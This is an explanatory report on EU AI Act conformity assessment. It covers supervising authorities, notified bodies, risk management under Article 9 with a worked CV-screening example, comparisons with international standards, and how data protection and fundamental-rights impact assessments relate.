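Member states were supposed to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the appointments, was still asking readers for missing information in June 2026.

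Delays in appointing notifying authorities do the most harm before release, because a company established in a country without one has nowhere to apply. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities responsible for assessors of AI-enabled medical devices. Notified bodies in other countries can partly make up for this, since certificates are valid throughout the EU, but only if they have time to spare.

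### The AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, it has also been the only authority responsible for two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which is one the Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

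National authorities still supervise some systems that a company builds on its own model. These are systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions. A national authority also supervises the CV tool if its maker buys the language model from another company, but if the model's developer launched a rival tool, the AI Office would supervise it.

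The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, copy records and order companies to explain their systems. It can also fine companies and impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

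Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is also responsible for third-party assessments of these systems before release. One example would be software that a company builds on its own general-purpose model to infer callers' emotions from their voices. The notified body carrying out the assessment acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect if the body does it badly.

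The paragraph's wording suggests that the Commission chooses the assessor. That would differ significantly from the ordinary procedure, in which a provider can look for a notified body known for being easy to deal with. A notified body that depends on the Commission for its next assignment has less reason to please the company it is assessing, even though the company still pays.

Few systems will go through this procedure. Among listed uses, only biometric systems can require a third-party assessment, and the Office is responsible for systems that a company builds on its own model only if they are not regulated products. Article 75(1e) therefore applies mainly to biometric systems from large AI developers and on large platforms. As with police systems, the same authority is responsible for assessment before release and enforcement afterwards.

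Staffing is a concern. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission estimated that the new supervisory tasks and an EU-level sandbox would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 people in July 2026. That unit has a different job, but its size gives an idea of the scale of the Office's work. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement in general, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

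The European Parliament and Council require the Office to have "adequate resources", but this doesn't override the EU's budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any particular sum. The Office can still recover the full cost of its enforcement work from companies that break the rules.

### How many notified bodies are there?

Nannini and colleagues found no notified bodies under the AI Act early in 2026. In March, two large certification companies announced progress. The German company DEKRA (2026) said the Dutch Accreditation Council had made it the first accredited certification body for biometric systems under the Act. Two weeks later, the British standards and certification group BSI (2026) announced a "temporary accreditation" from the same council. Both accreditations cover remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, the three types that later received AIB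 codes.

DEKRA described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" of these systems, which overstates what accreditation establishes. The Dutch council has confirmed that DEKRA is competent, but DEKRA could issue certificates under the AI Act only if a notifying authority designated it. Before relying on either company, a provider should look for it in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies, and check its codes.

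The number of bodies that will be designated by the end of 2026 is uncertain, because the companies' announcements concern accreditation rather than designation. Even two designated bodies would be an improvement for biometrics, since they could serve providers from every member state. But a provider would have little choice, and no alternative if both were busy.

### Lessons from medical devices

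Medical devices offer the best comparison for which there are figures, because the EU recently made all their notified bodies apply for new designations. The first designation under the Medical Devices Regulation came in January 2019, about 20 months after the regulation became law in May 2017. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications from manufacturers and issued 1,990 certificates, about one for every four applications. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly to prevent shortages in hospitals.

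The AI Act should produce a smaller backlog, because it exempts most existing systems and most listed uses need no notified body. Much of the medical backlog came from devices that were already on sale and needed new certificates. Still, judging by the medical figures, designating the assessors can take as long as assessing the products, and the EU tends to respond to delays by postponing the deadline.

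The same companies will also do much of the AI work. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the companies' European association, Team-NB, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB has an interest in quick designations for its members, but it also knows better than most how long the procedures take.

The postponement has eased the time pressure but not removed it. AESIA says that assessing a medical device can take up to 18 months. If an assessment takes that long, a company that wants to launch new tumour software on 2 August 2028 will have to apply by early February 2027. If its notified body waits until the last permitted day to apply for designation, only six months will remain for the authority to decide and for the notified body to finish its assessments.

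Legislators are negotiating a separate reform of medical device law, and TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that it could remove medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements. TÜV-Verband represents German testing companies, which would lose business if there were fewer independent checks. The warning still matters for planning, because a notified body has less reason to hire AI specialists now if those requirements may not apply to its main customers.

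### Who assesses in other countries

Vietnam's system is fairly close to the EU's. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026 and requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use, and again after significant changes. The Prime Minister draws up a list of high-risk systems and decides which need certification. For those, a registered or recognised certification organisation must carry out the assessment. Providers of other high-risk systems may assess themselves or hire such an organisation.

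Vietnam's government can move a use from self-assessment to outside certification by changing a list. The European Commission has a similar power over listed uses, but under more conditions. Vietnam could therefore react faster to a scandal over CV tools, for example, but it could also suddenly create a queue for certification. Systems in use before March 2026 generally have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health care, education and finance until 1 September 2027.

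South Korea relies much more on the company itself. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions. The maker of the CV tool must work out whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. It must then manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records of what it has done.

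The Korean company must try to obtain outside certification, but there is no penalty if it doesn't. The incentive is commercial, because public bodies are supposed to give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), which would matter far less to a large company than losing a government contract. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

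The United Kingdom has no general AI law that requires conformity assessment. Medical devices and some other products have their own rules, but the CV tool's maker could sell it there without any AI-specific assessment, as long as it complied with other laws, such as those on equality and data protection. The government instead wants to build a market in which companies buy independent assurance because customers, investors or insurers ask for it. In 2024 it estimated that 524 companies in the UK sold AI assurance services or products.

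An employer that buys an audit in such a market has to judge the auditor as well as the tool. In its roadmap of September 2025, the government acknowledges that quality is a problem. It proposes to start with the people who do the work, through a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually professional certification or registration. It also promises £11 million for new assurance methods. Accrediting the companies is harder because, as in the EU, many of the standards that an accreditation body would test them against don't exist yet.

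A British auditor's report doesn't replace an EU certificate. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a body from outside the EU can act as a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU that allows it. Without such an agreement, a British certification group that wants to assess football cameras for the European market needs a company in a member state.

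## How does conformity assessment differ from risk management?

An organisation managing risk asks what could go wrong and whether it can accept the risk that remains after it has taken precautions. In a conformity assessment, an assessor checks whether a system and its provider meet requirements that someone else has already written, so the two processes can lead to different conclusions about the same system. They overlap because the AI Act requires providers to manage risks, and the assessor examines that work.

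### One hazard, before and after a control

The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. In the extract on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page, harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person affected never notices it. This matters for the CV tool because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

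Suppose the tool's provider goes through the risk-management cycle for a single hazard:

1. Identify: the provider notices that the tool treats gaps in employment as a sign of a weak candidate, which could harm people who took parental leave or were ill.
2. Estimate: in tests, the tool ranks 20% of well-qualified applicants with a gap too low. The provider scores probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A probability above 10% scores 5, and losing the chance of an interview scores 3.
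3. Evaluate: the result is 15, and the provider has set its limit at 12, so it has to act.
4. Treat: the developers remove employment dates from the data and retrain the tool. It can still infer some gaps from the text, but the error rate falls to 4%.
5. Review: after release, the provider checks the estimate against real applications and repeats the cycle if necessary.

If 5,000 well-qualified people with a gap apply each year, the scores look like this:

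| | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked too low | 20% | 4% |
| People affected each year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Probability × severity | 5 × 3 = 15 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Compared with the limit of 12 | Too high | Acceptable |

The control reduces the number of people affected by four-fifths but the score by only a fifth, because this scale rates every probability from 1% to 10% the same. A weaker control that left the error rate at 9% would also have scored 12, with 450 people affected instead of 200. An assessor therefore needs the figures behind the scores. An acceptable score also does not make the remaining errors lawful. The applicants can complain if the errors amount to discrimination under equality law, whatever limit the company chose.

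### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 makes this cycle a legal duty for the system's whole life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter reading only the top ten CVs when the instructions say to read more. Data from monitoring after release may reveal further risks.

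Article 9 requires providers to address the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them, although its wording is unclear. Paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it has "identified and evaluated", which include those from misuse. However, paragraph 2(d) requires measures against the risks identified in intended use and doesn't mention the others, so a provider might wrongly conclude that it only has to evaluate misuse.

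Paragraph 5 also sets the order of the measures. The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". It then adds controls for risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The CV company could not just warn recruiters about employment gaps if retraining the tool would fix the problem.

The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. A company that measured a 4% error rate and then set its limit at 4% would break this rule. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

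Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Providers are therefore not responsible for everything a customer does, but some harms fall outside the risk-management process.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but in practice the provider decides first, and a notified body or market surveillance authority may disagree. The provider also has to consider the combined risk, because ten risks that are each barely acceptable could be unacceptable together.

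Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The legislators replaced this with a standard of technical feasibility, but did not adopt the European Parliament's proposal for an explicit reasonableness test.

Suppose a second control would cost the CV company €100,000 a year and reduce the number of people wrongly ranked too low from 200 to 150. On a cost-benefit reading, the company needs the control only if preventing one such error is worth more than €2,000. Supporters point out that the Act also aims to promote innovation, and that without some limit providers would have to pay for ever smaller improvements. Critics doubt that anyone can put a price on a fundamental right, particularly when the company saves money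 by accepting errors that deny applicants an interview.

The text seems to support the critics on design changes, because a change can be technically feasible without being affordable. Cost could more plausibly count in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but no court has settled this.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify levels either. It defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, which a software company may not know. A note recommends consultation to take different views into account, and the definitions allow organisations such as charities to represent the people affected.

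The draft may still change. DIN, the German standards institute, ran its public enquiry until 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That date would leave providers of listed uses about eight months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

### Risk management inside the conformity assessment

An assessor checks compliance with Article 9 along with the other requirements. The technical documentation must describe the risk-management system, and the quality management system must include it, so the assessor reviews it in both parts of the assessment. For the employment gaps, the assessor can check whether the provider set its threshold before testing and whether it tried a design change before relying on a warning.

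It is harder to check whether the list of hazards is complete. An assessor who starts from the provider's list will see how the provider dealt with employment gaps, but may also miss a hazard that the provider overlooked.

Such an omission can affect other requirements too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, calls risk management a "backbone" for the rest because it helps providers determine what counts as "effective" human oversight or "appropriate" statistical properties of data. If the CV company never considers employment gaps, it probably won't check whether its training data include enough people with them. Its data file may then look complete for the same reason its risk file does.

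### Whose risks, and whose tolerance?

Risk management outside the AI Act often has a different starting point, the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 23894, an international guidance standard from 2023, adapts the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning those of the organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 also advises organisations to consider consequences for individuals and society, but as part of managing risk to their own objectives.

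*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticises existing international standards for focusing on risks to the organisation rather than to individuals. The difference can decide whether a company acts. Suppose each of the 200 applicants has a one-in-a-thousand chance of suing the CV company and winning €20,000. The expected cost is 200 × 0.001 × €20,000, or €4,000 a year. To protect its own finances, the company would not spend €100,000 on the second control, even though 50 more people a year would get a fair chance. Article 9 requires the company to start from the harm to the applicants.

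The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader view of harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, covers harm to people, organisations, society and the environment, as well as the benefits of AI. The framework's four functions, listed in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), are govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibilities, works out where and how the system could cause harm, measures the risks and acts on them.

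NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. It defines risk tolerance as the organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". This definition suits a company risking its own money better than one risking a job applicant's career. But NIST does recommend that organisations stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk if, for example, severe harm is already occurring.

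| | Whose risks count | Who sets the limit | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | People whose health, safety or rights the system may affect | The provider, but authorities can challenge it | A notified body for some systems, and market surveillance authorities |
| Draft prEN 18228 | The same people | The provider, using objective criteria | Nobody under the standard itself |
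| NIST framework | People, organisations, society and the environment | The organisation, within the law | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Mainly the organisation, though it should consider others | The organisation | Nobody |

The draft European standard expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations face. Once the finished version is cited, it will give providers a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 can't do this because it contains only guidance, and the JRC explains that such documents don't qualify.

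NIST's framework is voluntary, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, but a customer can require a supplier to follow it. NIST is also revising it. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. An American company can still treat discrimination by a CV tool as a risk, and equality law gives it reason to, but the framework may offer less help with this in future.

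### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, but not against ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has these in place and follows them, usually by examining a sample of its work.

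Suppose the CV company also sells interview-scheduling software, and its certificate covers "the development of recruitment software". The auditor may have examined the scheduling project in detail and not looked at the CV tool at all. Even an auditor who chose the CV tool would mainly check whether the company had followed its own risk assessment procedure. The company could have done so and still accepted an error rate that breaches the AI Act. Autischer and colleagues also note that the standard is not a technical specification for individual systems, so certification doesn't automatically mean compliance.

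The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the Act's rules on quality management, for which the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including on their auditors' knowledge of AI. This should make a certificate more reliable evidence about the company's management, but the certificate still doesn't cover the CV tool. An employer shown an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should read its scope and ask for test results.

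### Which risks do the requirements mention?

An assessor who checks the Act one requirement at a time will look for some risks and not others. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, September 2026) investigates which risks such an assessor would look for.

One study first split Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act into 111 candidate requirements, using the Act's own numbering and words such as "shall". It then removed permissions, duties of the Commission or notified bodies, and sentences that only introduce or refer to other requirements, which left 87. Four raters with a background in AI sorted these by whether they directly address a source of risk specific to AI, prescribe a process, or require a document. Each rater recorded how confident they were, and the final vote gave more weight to more confident ratings.

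| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

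Only 27 requirements, or 31%, directly address an AI-specific source of risk. The raters also described the risk sources they saw, including in some requirements that were ultimately placed in another category. Two researchers merged the 107 descriptions into a list of 40 sources, including inaccurate data labels, automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and data poisoning (an attacker's tampering with the training data).

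One sentence on accuracy can require months of testing while another requires only the provider's contact details, so the 31% doesn't measure how important risk is in the Act. Sorting the requirements also took judgement, and the raters didn't always agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.69 overall but 0.61 on AI-specific risk, and one pair scored only 0.46 on that category. All four raters work at the same institution, so lawyers or doctors might have sorted the requirements differently.

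The most informative result is the zero for Article 9, which requires providers to look for risks but names no AI-specific sources of risk. An assessor could therefore find all 18 of its requirements met even if the provider's list of hazards had a serious gap. For this reason, Schnitzer and colleagues call their 40 sources a minimum and warn against using them as a compliance checklist.

They name three subjects that the 27 requirements don't explicitly address: model explainability, distribution shift and emergent behaviour. The gap in explainability looks smaller than they suggest, because their own list includes output that "lacks interpretability". Distribution shift happens when the data in use come to differ from the training data, for example when an outbreak changes which patients arrive at a hospital. A good robustness test might cover it, but a provider that tested only for faulty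 input would miss it. Emergent behaviour, which nobody designed or expected, has no close match in the list. It is also the hardest to write a requirement for, because legislators would have to describe the behaviour in advance.

### A system that conforms but carries an unlisted risk

Suppose the CV tool ranks 10% of well-qualified applicants too low, and its provider can justify that figure. A well-qualified woman applies to five employers. If each employer used a different tool with the same error rate, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five would rank her too low would be 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they all use the same tool and it ranks her CV the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

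Each employer would measure the same 10% error rate in both situations, so testing at any one employer would not reveal the problem. None of the 40 risk sources describes this problem either. An assessor could check the system against Articles 10 to 15 and find nothing wrong.

Whether the system conforms then depends on Article 9. A provider that knows it supplies most employers in a town could probably have foreseen the risk, and it could have reduced it, for example by fitting the tool more closely to each employer's vacancies. If so, its list of hazards was incomplete, and the system did not fully conform even though it passed the assessment. If the provider could not reasonably have foreseen the risk, or could not have reduced it through design or information, the system conforms even though the applicant is no better off.

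An authority that investigates later will find it hard to tell these situations apart, because harm tends to look more foreseeable once it has happened. Dated records of the hazards the provider considered and rejected would help. The authority can require the company to remove the risk in either case, since Article 82 also applies to systems that comply. Once monitoring reveals the problem, the provider must also evaluate it under Article 9, so a tool that conformed at first could later fail to conform without having changed.

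### A well-managed risk in a system that fails

The opposite case, where little risk remains but a requirement is unmet, is easier to decide. Suppose another company's CV tool makes very few errors, and trained recruiters review every low-ranked application. The company has identified the tool's hazards carefully and can show that the remaining risk is small. But the tool lacks the automatic event logging that Article 12 requires, so it fails the conformity assessment and the company cannot truthfully sign the declaration of conformity.

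Good results elsewhere don't make up for the missing logs. Article 9(4) lets providers seek an appropriate balance in how they fulfil the requirements, but it doesn't let them choose which ones to fulfil. The company has more discretion under Article 15, where an "appropriate" level of accuracy depends partly on the risk.

Under Article 83, if a system's CE mark, declaration of conformity or registration is missing, the authority tells the provider to fix this. If the provider doesn't, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

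Without logs, an outsider has little evidence for checking the company's claim that little risk remains, because that claim rests on the company's own account of how the tool behaves. The provider's contact details, which Schnitzer and colleagues cite as a requirement unrelated to any AI-specific risk, are also useful to a recruiter who finds a fault and needs to report it. For a good system, such requirements will sometimes be only bureaucracy.

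## How does conformity assessment differ from privacy and fundamental-rights impact assessments?

In a conformity assessment, a provider assesses its system for the use it intends, often before it knows which organisations will buy it. Two other assessments cover a particular organisation's plans. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU law already requires, covers a planned use of personal data. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which some deployers will need from 2 December 2027, covers the planned use of a high-risk AI system. A system can pass its conformity assessment and still be unsuitable for a particular job, and the organisation using it should find that out through these two assessments.

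### The data protection impact assessment

The DPIA comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. It must carry out a DPIA before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 names three cases in particular:

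- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, leading to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions; and
- systematic, large-scale monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

National data protection authorities publish lists of further cases that require a DPIA. A city council that wants to use the CV tool would almost certainly need one, because a low rank can keep an applicant from getting the job.

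A DPIA must contain at least four elements. For the council, they might look like this:

1. A description of the processing and its purpose: which parts of an application go into the tool, who sees the ranking, and how long the council keeps it.
2. An assessment of necessity and proportionality: if a post attracts 12 applicants, two members of staff can read every CV in a morning, so the council may not need the tool at all. With 900 applicants, it has a better case.
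3. An assessment of the risks to applicants: the tool might rank good candidates too low, or infer an illness from a gap in employment.
4. The measures planned against those risks: recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications, and the council deletes the rankings after six months.

The second element has no counterpart in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. An assessor applying those articles checks how well the tool ranks people, but does not have to ask whether a council with 12 applicants should use a tool to rank them.

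The council must also seek the advice of its data protection officer. The officer can be an employee, but the council may not instruct her on how to do this work or dismiss her for doing it. The council can overrule her, but she still has more protection than anyone who assesses a system under internal control.

If a high risk remains that the council cannot reduce by reasonable means, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. Under the GDPR's recitals, the council can consider cost and available technology when deciding what is reasonable. If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice and can extend that deadline by six weeks. It can also prohibit the processing.

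The GDPR already applies, so its DPIA requirement also covers systems that the AI Act will not regulate for years. A council that buys an existing CV-ranking tool in 2027 may not need a FRIA until August 2030, but it needs a DPIA before using the tool to rank applicants.

### What each assessment examines

| | Conformity assessment | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI system and its provider's quality management | An operation that uses personal data | A deployer's use of a high-risk system |
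| Who must do it | The provider | The controller | Certain deployers |
| Context | The intended purpose | The processing actually planned | The use actually planned |
| Result | A declaration of conformity and a CE mark | A judgement on necessity, proportionality and risk | An account of risks and precautions, sent to an authority |

An organisation can have more than one of these roles. If the CV tool's maker trains it on real applications, the maker decides how to use those people's data, so it is a controller as well as a provider and may need its own DPIA. The council is a controller of its applicants' data and a deployer of the tool.

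The provider's declaration that the tool complies with data protection law gives the council little assurance, because the provider can promise that the tool is able to delete a ranking but not that the council will delete it. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that, apart from two specific provisions on using data, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. A CE mark is therefore no defence if the council had no lawful reason to process the applications.

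### Which deployers need a FRIA?

Article 27 of the AI Act, which requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment, applies to far fewer organisations than the GDPR. It covers only systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, excluding critical infrastructure. The deployer must generally be a public body or a private organisation that provides public services, such as education, health care or social housing. However, any deployer must do the assessment if it uses the system to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance.

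| Deployer and system | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| City council with the CV tool | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Supermarket chain with the same tool | Almost certainly | No |
| Bank with credit-scoring software | Yes | Yes |
| Football club with face-recognition cameras | Yes | No |
| Public hospital with the tumour software | Yes | No |

The hospital needs no FRIA because its software counts as high-risk as a medical device, not because its use is listed. The difference between the first two rows is harder to defend. A village council that hires three people a year must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, but a supermarket chain that rejects 100,000 applicants with the same tool need not, although the possible harm is the same. Legislators may have treated councils more strictly because people can't choose another one, though applicants can't easily avoid the largest employer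 in town either.

Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a commercial form, follows the six items in Article 27. The deployer describes:

- the processes in which it will use the system;
- the period and frequency of use;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the human oversight measures; and
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

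The deployer does this before first use and updates the assessment when one of the items changes. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work, but a village may learn little about its own applicants from a FRIA done for a city with thousands of them.

The six items a fundamental-rights impact assessment (FRIA) must cover do not include necessity or proportionality. A deployer could describe a serious risk accurately, set up a complaints desk and go ahead without having to write down why the benefit justifies the harm. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but it does not have to wait for a reply. The GDPR is stricter on both points. Most public authorities must at least make some of this information public, by entering summaries of their FRIA and any DPIA in the EU database when they register their use of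 a system.

### One document or two?

A DPIA covers risks to all of people's rights and freedoms, including the right not to suffer discrimination, so it overlaps with a FRIA more than its name suggests. The original AI Act said the FRIA was to "complement" an existing DPIA, which left deployers unsure how much they had to repeat. The European Parliament and Council settled this in 2026 by allowing a deployer whose DPIA already meets an Article 27 obligation to refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA. The deployer must still add whatever the DPIA lacks. For the council's recruitment tool, that would probably include how often the council uses it and how recruiters oversee it.

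The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, published on a Catalan website for data protection officers, shows how one document can cover both assessments. The organisation describes the project, the AI system and the parties involved once, then decides separately whether it needs each assessment. The data protection part covers proportionality and the opinions of the people whose data the organisation will use.

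The separate decisions matter because an organisation can have one duty without the other. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that anyone who needs a FRIA most likely needs a DPIA too, but that the reverse isn't necessarily true. Roccia reports the remark, made at a conference in mid-2026, in *A view from Brussels*. A court that uses AI to research the law in statutes and anonymised judgments might be an exception to the first part. It would need a FRIA but perhaps no DPIA, since the software might process no personal data.

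Official help with both assessments is late or unfinished. The AI Office must provide a FRIA questionnaire, but it was still a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, which comes with a notice explaining who needs a FRIA and when. Deployers will have to use the template once the Commission has adopted it, and an online version should make it easier to fill in.

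The Commission and the EDPB are also writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. According to Roccia, these could confirm that one document can serve as both assessments. In November 2025, the head of the EDPS, the EU institutions' own data protection authority, expected the guidelines early in 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By January, the EDPB and EDPS were promising them for "later this year". In mid-2026, Roccia still expected a first draft soon and a final version by the end of the year, but the guidelines had apparently not come out by early December.

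The DPIA may also get a standard form. In April 2026 the EDPB put a draft template out for consultation, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB Publishes Draft DPIA Template For Public Consultation* (2026). If the EDPB and the AI Office group the same questions differently, a deployer cross-referencing the two forms will have to search for the matching parts.

### Have GDPR reforms changed the DPIA?

The rules on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) have not changed yet. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes in the Digital Omnibus, which it published alongside a separate proposal on AI. The Digital Omnibus would replace national lists of the processing that does and doesn't require a DPIA with EU-wide lists, and introduce a common template and method. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, described the proposal as still going through the legislative process in late October 2026.

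The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and talks with the Parliament come next. They want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The definition could matter more for DPIAs than any template, because an organisation needs a DPIA only if it processes personal data, and a narrower definition would exempt some organisations.

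### Methods for assessing rights

Deployers that don't want to wait for the official template can choose among several methods. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer organisation, compared four:

| Method | Strengths | Limitations |
|---|---|---|
| FRAIA (Netherlands) | Guided discussion among people from several disciplines | Can become superficial without a facilitator |
| APDCAT (Catalonia's data protection authority) | Fits the AI Act and the context of use | No specific guidance on public participation |
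| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Involves affected people, and includes the option of stopping the project | Tools for involving people still in development |
| Draft led by ECNL, a non-profit legal centre | Fits the AI Act, with technical, legal and social expertise behind it | Needs a multidisciplinary group and documented reasons |

HUDERIA gives teams the option of stopping a project, which is valuable because Article 27 doesn't mention that option. A team that has to consider dropping a project is more likely to ask whether it is worth the harm.

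The methods also have to express how serious an effect on a right is. APDCAT's free software, released in October 2026, rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers. The Commission's research department published this note, but it is not official guidance. The method for these researchers grades likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

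The ban on averaging is sensible, because applicants who suffer discrimination gain nothing from the CV tool's small effect on other rights. Suppose the council did use numbers from 1 to 4, and rated the tool's effect on privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of association at 1 each but discrimination at 4. The average would be 1.75, which looks mild despite the highest possible rating for discrimination.

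CECU compared the methods' designs, so its table can't show which of them finds the most problems or leads deployers to change their plans. Giving several teams the same system and comparing the risks they find would provide better evidence. According to the European Commission, each participant in the AI Office's planned trial of its template will instead apply it to one of its own systems, and if too many volunteer, the Office will select a balanced mix of uses, countries and sizes of organisation. The trial should reveal confusing questions, but it won't show whether two councils with the same tool would reach the same conclusions. Deployers who volunteer are also probably more conscientious than average.

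Experience with DPIAs gives some reason for caution. CECU finds that they are often minimal, and that organisations neither publish them nor involve the public. The GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of the people concerned only "where appropriate", which makes this step easy to skip. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on the FRIA template and to write guidance on conducting the assessment. The current consultation partly meets the first request, but getting councils in 27 countries to consult their job applicants is harder than consulting the public on a template.

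### What the provider has to pass on

The council can't judge the CV tool's risks without information that only the provider has. Article 13 of the AI Act therefore requires instructions for use that cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may endanger people's rights and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The council must use this information in its DPIA (Article 26(9)) and when it describes risks in a FRIA (Article 27).

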